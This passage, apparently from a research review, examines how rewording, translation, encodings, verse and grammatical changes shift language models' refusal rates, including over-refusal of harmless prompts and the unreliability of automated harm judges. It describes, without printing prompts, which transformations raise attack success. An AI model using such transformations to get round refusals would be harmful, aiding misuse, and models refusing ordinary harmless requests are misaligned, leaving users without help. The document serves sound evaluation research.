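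They also calculated that the union would have been 26 to 58%, depending on the model, if harmful responses had fallen on prompts independently in each form. The observed union was 12 to 28%. They conclude that drawing five times does not by itself explain the larger union.

This second argument is weaker, because some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful response in any wording. Suppose wording had no effect, a fifth of the prompts had a 50% chance of a harmful response on each try, and the rest had none. The ASR would be 10%, and five tries would give a union rate of about 19%. That is well below the 41% calculated for independent draws, even though chance alone produced the differences between tries. The comparison shows that the same prompts tend to fail in several forms, but only the repeat test can separate the effect of wording from chance.

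Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the test on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), four small open models answered 876 AdvBench and HarmBench prompts five times each at temperature zero, and the label changed at least once for 5 to 12% of the prompts. Some of these changes occurred because the judge gave identical responses different labels. Larsen also used three labels, so a change from full to partial refusal counted. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with the zero that Zhou and colleagues found, but they make it risky to assume that Gemini's figure would also be zero.

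Other evidence suggests that rewording a question usually changes a model's answers more than random variation between responses does. Faghih and colleagues gave four models the same questions in seven wordings and collected five responses to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers disagreed 17.2% of the time across different wordings, compared with 6.6% when the wording stayed the same.

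The union rate depends on the number of forms tested, so two union rates are comparable only if the researchers used the same set of forms. In Zhou and colleagues' data, testing a single form revealed on average 53% of the prompts that failed in at least one of the five forms. Testing three revealed 85%, and testing four revealed 93%. The fifth form still added failures, so a sixth would probably have added more.

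The results are also limited because three of the four new forms came from the same translation tools, and the only languages tested were English and Chinese. The indirect questions, which did not use those tools, exposed 1.1% to 4.6% of prompts on their own in the three models for which Zhou and colleagues give figures. This is some evidence that the effect is not limited to machine translation. Newer models may behave differently from these five. Many products also run with more randomness, which would probably raise the union further. In Larsen's tests, the share of prompts whose labels changed rose to between 13% and 24% at a temperature of 1.

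### Harmless requests that become refusals

Rewording can also make a model refuse something harmless. Zhou and colleagues put the 250 harmless XSTest prompts through the same process and counted those that a model answered in the standard wording but refused in another form. The share was 6% for both GPT models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3. These shares are similar to or larger than those for harmful prompts, so rewording seems to make the models less consistent in both directions. However, the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, so the two sets of figures are not a matched comparison.

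In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) examined over-refusal on a larger scale. They took 2,000 harmless prompts from three existing benchmarks, generated five paraphrases of each, and used automatic filters to remove paraphrases that differed too much from the original or seemed unsafe. The resulting dataset, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts. Two Llama 2 models from 2023 refused about 60% of them, while seven other models refused between 2% and 8%.

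Anonto and colleagues argue that an over-refusal rate doesn't measure whether a model refuses consistently. Mistral 7B (2023) and Qwen3 8B (2025) both refused about 4.7% of the prompts. For each refusal, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered and calculated a "confusion" score for the contrast. The score was high for 40.9% of Mistral 7B's refusals (roughly 204) and 0.4% of Qwen3 8B's (roughly 2).

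The difference is striking but hard to interpret. The score combines three measures of how differently the model processes the refused prompt and the answered ones, so it rises as the texts become less alike. A high score could therefore sometimes mean that the refused prompt really was different. The score also doesn't count how often a model answered one paraphrase of a request and refused another, which would have been a more direct measure and is possible with the data set's structure.

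Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, provide clearer evidence that small wording changes affect refusal. They replaced one influential word with a synonym in each of a set of harmless prompts that a model had refused. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models. Replacing a word that had little influence on the model changed the rate by at most 2 points, so retrying alone does not explain the drop. But they chose the influential words using measurements from inside a model, so an arbitrary synonym would usually have a smaller effect.

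### Ability scores also vary with wording

Researchers had already found this problem in tests of ability. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. *State of What Art?* (2024) reported that paraphrasing the instructions changed both models' scores and their ranking, and called for tests with many wordings.

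*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects from rewording in eight open models, using about 20 versions of each problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one version but only 38.2% in every version. The 38.2% is low partly because one mistake in about 20 attempts counts as a failure, just as one harmful response is enough to count toward the union rate. The researchers used language models to check that the versions had the same answer, but did not compare those checks with human judgment.

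*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the variation to rigid scoring rules that miss correct answers in an unexpected format, rather than to the models. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average accuracy of two older models varied between paraphrases with standard deviations of only 1 to 2 percentage points. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that the strongest models' accuracy on questions from a law school admission test stayed at 97 to 99% whether they received no extra instructions, an expert role or a fixed format. That study changed only the instructions around the questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the text itself and found that typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a broad knowledge test by about 2%.

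### Small averages and large effects

Ordinary rewording hardly changed the average ASR in Zhou and colleagues' study, while the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark raised it from about 4% to about 55%. Part of the explanation is that an average records only the net change:

$$\text{change in ASR}=\frac{\text{newly harmful}-\text{newly safe}}{n}$$

The ordinary rewordings, which were not chosen for their effect on refusal, changed the outcome for a small share of prompts. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. To raise the ASR from 4% to 55%, a transformation must change the outcome from safe to harmful for at least half of all prompts, with few changes the other way.

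A translation or close paraphrase usually keeps the overt cues of harm in AdvBench and HarmBench requests. When Golchin and Wetter removed those cues, the ASR rose steeply, even though the new prompts were still prose. Whether the cues remain may therefore matter more than how strange the prompt looks. That would fit both results, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it.

The choice of language matters too. These models know Chinese well, and SORRY-Bench also found smaller effects for Chinese than for less common languages. Zhou and colleagues give two further reasons why their figures are lower than those in early studies of translation. Safety training has improved since then, and the early studies did not check whether the translated requests were still harmful.

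Some changes that seem ordinary have large effects. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 100 harmful JailbreakBench prompts in seven other grammatical forms and sent them to 16 open models. They tried each prompt ten times and counted it as successful if any response was harmful. For every model, the success rate of the most effective form was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than that of the original instructions.

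Counting any success in ten tries magnifies differences, so a rise from 5% to 20% on one try becomes a rise from 40% to 89% on ten. In a small model that Klerings and colleagues examined more closely, the worst form added 60 percentage points with ten tries and 24 with a single response at minimum randomness. Even 24 points is far more than the largest increase in Zhou and colleagues' study, so the counting method explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

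Klerings and colleagues trace the rest partly to training. In three public collections of training data, between 59% and 87% of the English prompts they classified ended with an instruction, not a question. When they trained a model using only instructions as safety examples, the ASR with ten tries reached 85% in the worst of the other grammatical forms. When they varied the grammar of those examples, the ASR fell to 8% in that form but rose from 0% to 23% for plain instructions, perhaps because the model had seen fewer examples of refusing them.

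## Does the model refuse the harm or the unfamiliar form?

When a model's refusal rate changes after a transformation, the new form is only one possible cause. The transformation may also have changed the request's meaning, made it unreadable to the model, or added text that itself affected the rate. Researchers can check for each of these, but they also need to test harmless prompts in the same form to find out whether the model refuses because of the content or the form.

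### Is it still the same request?

The usual check is an intent rating, in which a person or a model compares each transformed prompt with its base prompt and decides whether both have the same aim. Zhou and colleagues checked their reworded prompts this way, but they used the same model to rate intent and judge the responses, so the same misunderstanding could have affected both. They also note that no standard test exists for this kind of rating.

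A rewritten prompt can keep its harmful subject but ask for something different. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes an experiment with 116 prompts and eight models. Refusal rose from 52% to 88% when the researchers turned requests to do something into questions about whether it was acceptable. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten prompts as misconduct. But an employee who asks whether forging a sick note is acceptable hasn't asked for the note. An intent rating should therefore also cover what a response must contain to satisfy the user.

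### Can the model still read it?

A researcher can test comprehension by asking the model to restate the transformed prompt, or by looking for signs of understanding in its response. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took the second approach in *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026), using 105 harmful tasks and six models. They counted a task as understood only if the response identified the task and treated it as the request to answer. A refusal could pass this test, but merely translating the prompt could not.

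In plain English, every model understood at least 97% of the tasks and had an attack success rate (ASR) below 3%, so the low ASR mostly reflected real refusals. Results in other forms were harder to interpret. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had an ASR of 2.9% both in a simple cipher and in Toki Pona, a constructed language with a tiny vocabulary, but it understood 96.2% of the tasks in the cipher and only 15.2% in Toki Pona. The cipher result is therefore good evidence that the model resists harmful requests in that form, while the Toki Pona result is hardly any evidence. For two Claude models, every prompt in the cipher led to a blocked or empty response, so their ASR of zero doesn't show whether they could recognise the harm.

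Understanding didn't guarantee refusal either. When the tasks were expressed in formal logic, GPT-4o understood 94.3% of them and gave harmful help with 52.4%. Another test used three English versions of the Toki Pona prompts, each more explicit than the last. All six models' comprehension rose by 15 to 41 percentage points from the vaguest version to the clearest, but the ASR rose for only some of them.

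The comprehension figures are rough. Two people independently labelled the Toki Pona responses and agreed on 74% to 82% of them, depending on the model. For Qwen3-Max, the judge model labelled 41% of the tasks as understood, while the two people labelled 25% and 7%. The scoring rules also differed by language. A bare refusal counted as understanding if the request was in plain English, but in Toki Pona the model had to name the task. For GPT-4o in Toki Pona, the strictest and most lenient combinations of the two people's labels put understanding at 8% and 27%, so it was low in either case.

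A model may not understand a transformed prompt even when the prompt's intent is intact. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that a judge found the intent intact in 99.7% of a set of translated jailbreak prompts. Yet in Bengali, refusal rose by 28 and 41 points for two small models from 2024. Responses that weren't refusals were also less harmful outside English. The researchers concluded that the models were worse at following the long role-play instructions, not safer. A limit on response length may also have lowered the harm scores, because it cut off more of the responses in other scripts.

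Harmless tasks can also test comprehension, especially for models that act through software tools. If a model can't filter job applicants by qualification, its failure to filter them by sex is little evidence that it refused the harm. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), Bonás, Laitz and colleagues paired harmful workplace requests with legitimate ones, and the models completed 82.8% of 3,300 attempts at the legitimate tasks.

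### Was anything else added?

Researchers often add text to a transformed request, such as a note that it is encoded or instructions for handling it. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, for example, gave models an analytical task along with each restyled text. Researchers can separate the effect of the added text from that of the transformation by adding the same text to the untransformed request.

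The text around a request can greatly affect whether a model refuses it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests about criminal cases when the prompt began by claiming legal authority, such as that of a lawyer or a supreme court. The effect persisted when the researchers reworded the claim, although its size changed. For one model, the new wording raised refusals from 34 to 57 out of 200.

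Without this control, the possible causes of a refusal can't be separated. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) compared several ways of framing a harmful request, but the models also received a label naming the framing. The paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish the effect of the wording from that of the label.

### Harmless prompts in the same encoding

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, combined these checks with a harmless control. They gave JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts to four small open models from 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sent each prompt once in plain English and once in an encoding that replaces some of its characters, with a line before the encoded version saying that the request was encoded. The encoding is exactly reversible, so the request itself stayed the same.

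The table shows the refusal rates and, in percentage points, the harm gap between them.

| Model (2024) | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Gap, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded | Gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

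A test with only harmful prompts would rank Llama first on the encoded requests, although Llama refused the harmless ones just as often. Qwen and Mistral would score the same, although Qwen's harm gap was more than twice as large. Mistral would also appear much safer with the encoding, since its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 38% to 91%. But its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose even more, from 1% to 63%.

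Across the four models, refusal of harmful prompts varied by 57 points in plain English but only 8 in the encoding. Four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. Refusal of harmless prompts varied by 15 points in plain English and 69 in the encoding. The harm gap fell clearly for three models, but Mistral's fell by 9 points, which is within the margin of error.

Poor comprehension doesn't explain the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode and restate the prompts, success rates ranged from 88% to 98% across models. The models did about equally well on harmful and harmless prompts, with the largest difference, 10 percentage points, for Tülu.

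Few researchers have run this kind of control with harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues read 11 papers on attacks that transform prompts, and only one, by Handa and colleagues in 2025, had measured how often the transformed versions of a set of harmless prompts were wrongly flagged. The rate reached 40% for gpt-oss-20b. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had used a single harmless prompt as a control and noticed that one model refused it under some attacks.

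Newer benchmarks often leave out the control as well. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied 21 transformations to 538 risky Chinese prompts. Across four models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1–3% to 12–30%.

### Separating the announcement from the encoding

The encoded prompts differed from the plain ones in both the encoding and the added announcement. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a third version that put the announcement before a request in ordinary English. This table gives the harm gap for each version. The figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

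| Model (2024) | Plain | Announcement only | Announcement and encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

Llama's gap shrank by 84 points, 67 of them from the announcement alone, which raised its refusal of harmless requests in plain English from 10% to 83%. The announcement also caused most of Tülu's drop. For Qwen, the encoding accounted for 25 of the 27 points lost. Mistral's gap seemed to grow with the announcement and shrink with the encoding, but the growth was within the margin of error.

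Without this version, the researchers would have attributed all of Llama's loss to the encoding. The control is imperfect because it announces an encoding that isn't there, and a model might react to that contradiction. The researchers also didn't test encoded text without the announcement, so they can't tell whether the encoding and the announcement have a stronger effect together than separately.

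### The same model at three stages of training

Tülu's developers published a copy of the model after each of three stages of safety and instruction training. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example responses. In the second, it learned from preferences between pairs of responses, and in the third, from rewards on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues tested all three copies.

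| | After imitation | After preferences | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refused, plain | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Harmless refused, plain | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Harm gap, plain | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Harmful refused, encoded | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Harmless refused, encoded | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Harm gap, encoded | 20 | 29 | 46 |

Between the first copy and the last, the harm gap on encoded prompts rose by 26 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 38. Refusal of harmful encoded prompts fell from 99% to 94%, a change of only five prompts, which could be chance. A developer who looked only at this refusal rate would conclude that the later training had achieved nothing or done slight damage.

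The plain prompts are needed to interpret that improvement. The researchers at first measured only encoded prompts, saw refusals of harmless prompts fall from stage to stage, and concluded that training was repairing the effect of the encoding. They withdrew the claim when they found that refusals of harmless prompts had fallen in plain English too. Both gaps grew by about the same amount, so the model was 35 points worse on encoded prompts after the first stage and 34 after the last. The result comes from one training method applied to one small model, and other methods might narrow the difference.

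### A lower threshold or a lost distinction?

The harm gap has a weakness of its own. It shrinks whenever both refusal rates get close to 0% or 100%, even if the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, treats the ability to distinguish and the readiness to refuse as separate quantities. If $H$ is the share of harmful prompts refused and $F$ the share of harmless prompts refused, they are

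$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate the two kinds of prompt better. A lower $c$, the refusal threshold, means that the model refuses more readily.

Applying these formulas to the first table of refusal rates shows that $d'$ fell from 2.6 to 1.9 for Qwen, from 2.6 to 1.5 for Tülu and from 2.0 to 1.0 for Mistral. The threshold also fell for all three, so the encoding made these models more ready to refuse and worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

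Llama's result is more ambiguous. On prompts in plain English, its $d'$ was 2.7. If it had kept that ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and only lowered its threshold until it refused 99% of the harmless ones, it would have refused almost 100% of the harmful ones. A test with 100 prompts of each kind can't distinguish that from the 99% the researchers observed for both. The harm gap of zero shows that Llama's refusals were useless for telling the prompts apart, but not that the model had lost the ability to recognise harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle this with refusal rates so close to the maximum.

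Some changes mainly move the threshold for refusing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The effect on their ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones was smaller and varied between models. More explicit prompts also increased refusal without reliably improving that ability. The evidence is limited for the three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, because the researchers tested each on only 28 to 30 requests.

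Even an addition with no content can shift a model's refusal threshold. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to requests that had nothing to do with images. They tested 17 open models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, towards more refusal in 10 and less in 7. One small Qwen model went from refusing 40% of harmless requests to 74%, and a version of the older LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 62% of harmful requests to 29%. In all 14 settings where refusal changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, it moved in the same direction for both. If the test had used only harmful requests, the Qwen model would have seemed safer and the LLaVA model less able to recognise harm.

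### A second encoding and other limits

The comparison between the four models relies on one encoding. Zhang and colleagues tried seven, but with most of them the models either couldn't read the prompts or often just repeated them. Only one other encoding was usable on more than one model, and it gave different results.

Llama refused 59% of harmful prompts and 41% of harmless ones in the second encoding, a harm gap of 18 points, compared with zero in the first. Qwen's gap was 77 points, almost as large as in plain English. Tülu had refused too many harmless prompts in the first encoding. In the second, it refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but it also refused only 44% of harmful ones, which was too few. Mistral refused every prompt of both kinds, but it couldn't read any of them, so its result isn't evidence of how it responds to harm. The complete loss of Llama's harm gap is therefore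 specific to that model and the first encoding.

The researchers note that the way they chose usable encodings may also have favoured those with smaller gaps. They chose the encodings and set the cut-offs using the same 200 prompts on which they report results, and have not repeated the test on other prompts.

They also defined refusal broadly, telling the judge, GPT-5 mini, to count replies that only repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. Two models from other developers rechecked a sample of verdicts and put an estimated 49% and 63% of the judge's refusals in this category. Such replies are unhelpful, but they don't show that the model objected to anything. Leaving out the replies that repeated the encoded text changed Llama's gap by only 0.2 points, so repetition did not produce the main result.

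### Which features of a poem matter?

The same question arises for verse, which differs from prose in many ways at once. Bisconti and colleagues concluded from their 2025 tests that "surface form alone" could get past refusals. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested that idea with an ablation study, in which they added and removed poetic devices.

They divided poetic devices into three levels. The first covers sound, vocabulary and sentence structure. The second covers rhyme, metre and stanzas, and the third covers imagery. If a device causes the failure, removing it from a poem that drew a harmful response should make the model refuse, and adding it to a prose prompt that drew a safe response should make the model comply. They tested single devices first, then groups and combinations.

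Removing rhyme moved the model's response towards refusal for only 5 of 30 poems. In one case, the model still gave a harmful response after the poem had lost several metrical devices, and refused only when almost nothing poetic remained.

Vocabulary had a more consistent effect. Outcomes changed when the researchers moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose prompts into the poems, but not when they swapped in fairly neutral terms. This supports their conclusion that verse works through style and vocabulary together, and qualifies the earlier claim that surface form alone is enough.

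The model evidently processed verse differently from prose. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 98.5% accuracy using the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each part of the text as it writes. The classifier could predict whether a response would be harmful with only about 66% accuracy.

These results all come from one model, Qwen3-14B, and a few changed outcomes among 30 pairs are weak evidence about any particular device. All the prompts were also harmful, so the researchers couldn't measure whether verse, like the encoding, changes how the model refuses harmless requests.

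### Sensible caution or a failure to recognise harm?

A developer could defend refusing all encoded text by arguing that attackers send it and few legitimate users do, so refusal would inconvenience few people. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether such refusal is desirable, and argue only that a test needs to distinguish it from recognising harm. The defence is much weaker for verse or less common languages, because many of the people refused would have ordinary requests.

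Llama's behaviour doesn't look like a sensible policy of caution about encoded text. It refused 83% of harmless requests in readable English because the line before them mentioned an encoding, yet it failed to refuse 41% of harmful requests in the second encoding. A separate filter that detects encoded text could apply that caution more consistently.

It is hard to tell from a model's responses whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and didn't act on it. For translated requests, the evidence points to a failure to act. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in less common languages while continuing to answer harmless ones, so they were not refusing the unfamiliar form. Measurements from inside the models could still separate harmful from harmless prompts. *Decided Upstream,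 Written Late* (2026) similarly found that one multilingual model's internal signal for harm was shared across languages but largely separate from the later changes that produce a refusal.

Whether models recognise harm in encoded prompts is an open question. Zhang and colleagues looked for a signal of harm inside four models. They withdrew an initial finding that the signal was almost intact, because their method had partly been recognising individual prompts it had already seen in plain English. On prompts it hadn't seen, the signal was weaker than in plain English. This hints that encoding damages recognition, but they consider 100 prompts of each kind too few to conclude that. The answer matters to developers, who need to repair the link between recognition and refusal if the model recognises the harm but doesn't use that information, or provide more or better safety training data if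 the encoding prevents recognition.

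## Can the judges of the answers be trusted on transformed prompts?

Text in an unusual form can cause errors by the judge as well as by the model being tested. If the judge makes more mistakes on responses to transformed prompts than on responses to plain ones, the attack success rate (ASR) will change even when the model behaves the same way.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but a list of English phrases won't match a refusal in Swahili.

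A trained classifier is a model that has learned to sort text from labelled examples. HarmBench's judge is one, and it decides whether a response carries out a described harmful behaviour. Other classifiers come from content moderation. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that these check whether a response contains harmful content, not whether it fulfils the request. A response can contain abuse without answering the question, or answer it in neutral language.

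A general language model with a rubric (written scoring instructions) can read more languages and styles than most classifiers. However, its verdicts depend on the rubric's wording, and it may refuse to assess harmful text. To avoid such refusals, Mu used a model with its refusals removed.

Some researchers use a panel of models and take the majority verdict, as in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark. A vote cancels out mistakes that the judges make independently, but not those they share. Researchers usually check other judges against human judges, who are slow and expensive and need to know the language of the response.

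### Why transformed prompts are harder to judge

A transformed prompt often produces a response in an equally unusual form. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* calls for reasonable efforts to decode such responses and for judges to use the base prompt as context when scoring what a user could learn from them. It has separate ratings for whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. MLCommons still had to leave one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in its automated judging.

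Some responses are too garbled to judge as safe or harmful. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), a model judge labelled 129 of 311 Swahili responses from Llama 3 8B (2024) unsafe and 94 invalid. It labelled no English responses invalid. The unsafe responses make up 41% of all the Swahili responses, but 59% if the invalid ones are left out.

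Judges can also misjudge responses that mix warnings with harmful help. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies compared a model judge with human annotators on responses from two 2024 models in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Jailbreak prompts produced the most disagreements in every non-English language in which they were tested. The most common reason was that the judge accepted harmful information because the response opened with a warning, a mistake that makes a model look safer than it is.

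### How judge errors change the score

Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts the ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful by mistake. If $a$ is the true share of harmful responses, the judge correctly flags $\mathrm{TPR}\times a$ of all responses and wrongly flags $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$, so the expected score is

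$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. Both models give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet one model scores 46% and the other 60%. This table shows the error rates those figures imply, using 100 responses from each model.

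| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful and flagged | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Harmless but flagged | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct labels | 80 | 80 |
| ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more harm from Model A and raises more false alarms about Model B. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case from a published study, in which two judges often mistook the distinctive way that Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, responded safely for harm. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

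### False differences between plain and transformed prompts

The same thing can happen when one model receives two forms of a prompt. In this invented example, the judge is accurate on responses to plain prompts, but it too often labels harmless verse as harmful and often misses harm in hidden text.

| Form of prompt | True rate | TPR | FPR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 90% | 2% | 6.4% |
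| Verse | 5% | 90% | 25% | 28.3% |
| Hidden text | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11.0% |

A researcher would conclude that verse had more than quadrupled the ASR, when it had no effect. Hidden text would look like a minor problem, although half of the responses to it were harmful.

If the judge's error rates stayed the same across forms, the measured change would be the true change multiplied by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, so a real effect would look smaller. The judge could create a false effect only if its error rates changed with the transformation.

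The formula can also be used to check which published results judge error could explain. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark reported a rise from about 4% to 55%. If the true rate had stayed at 4%, its judges would have had to flag more than half of all harmless responses to transformed prompts, which is possible but would require a very bad panel. The average rate of unsafe responses in the MLCommons benchmark rose much less, from 11.08% to 18.65%. An increase of about 9 percentage points in the FPR would be enough to produce that rise, and MLCommons found that its model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. It also lists judge behaviour as one possible reason why three of the eight models seemed safer under attack than without it.

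### Judges at the level of a coin toss

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) reports the most pessimistic results on model judges, from an audit based on 6,642 human labels. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench prompts to four open models from 2024 and 2025 using five methods. One method repeated the plain request, and the others added computer-generated strings to it, changed characters at random, or had a second model rewrite it. None used verse or translation.

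People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated whether the model had tried to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' labelling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

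They then tested four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, on 2,746 of these responses. For each combination of model and attack, half the responses were harmful. The judges did little better than chance, with an average accuracy that the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the cut-off for calling a response harmful didn't help much. For one judge and one model, the probability that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

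A judge with 50% accuracy on a balanced set has equal true and false positive rates. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is then the same whatever the true rate is, so it contains no information about the model.

The paper evidently swaps two percentages in its breakdown of the 6,642 labels. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also reports that the number of responses fell with each step from 1 to 5 on the harm scale, which couldn't happen if 78% of them were rated 3 or higher.

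### Which responses did people label?

These labels are limited because people labelled only the responses that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT trained on examples, had already marked as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues filtered the responses this way to save money, since most responses to attacks are obvious refusals.

The near-chance accuracy applies to a difficult selection of responses, because the screening removed the ones that are easiest to judge. The first judge had already mislabeled every harmless response in the test as harmful, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. When three of the four judges were wrong about a response, the fourth usually was too. The study also can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

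The effect of the transformations on the judges' accuracy is also uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests were among the hardest to judge. HarmBench's classifier labeled only 45% of them correctly, and unusual prompts can't have caused those errors.

Still, the finding matters for any ASR, because the score is calculated from the flagged responses. A judge's labels can match people's on most responses but give an ASR several times too high. Suppose a judge correctly labels 900 refusals as harmless and flags 100 other responses, of which 22 are harmful. It has labelled 92% of the 1,000 responses correctly, but the resulting ASR is 10% when the true rate is 2.2%.

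Repeated tries make this worse because each one is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag a response as harmful. The attack that changes characters at random made up to 10,000 tries per prompt. On the smallest model, it had the highest ASR before Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's score by the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful, and the lowest afterward. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each prompt instead of stopping at the first.

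Union rates have the same weakness. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe model tested with five forms of each prompt will have a union rate of nearly 10%.

### Why other studies find close agreement

Many researchers report that their judges agree well with people. Souly and colleagues found no jailbreak method on which StrongREJECT's scores differed substantially from human scores, and Zhou and colleagues found close agreement on reworded prompts. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 between a model judge and native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though the sample had only 80 examples.

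Mu's comparison is the most useful because it includes HarmBench's classifier, which Schwinn and colleagues also tested. Mu ran six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the first set, 400 responses, including refusals, from 2023 models, HarmBench's classifier was right 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT 89.5%. The best judge, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, reached 92.3%. Since HarmBench's classifier did much worse in Schwinn and colleagues' study, the choice of responses must account for much of the gap.

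Mu's second set shows that obvious refusals aren't the whole explanation. It contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini (2024), with all refusals removed, to attacks that included disguised and encoded requests. StrongREJECT still judged 93.0% of them correctly. But these responses weren't selected because a judge had flagged them, and only 73 were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Its results imply 30 false alarms and 18 missed cases, which partly cancelled out, so its ASR was 26% instead of the true 22%.

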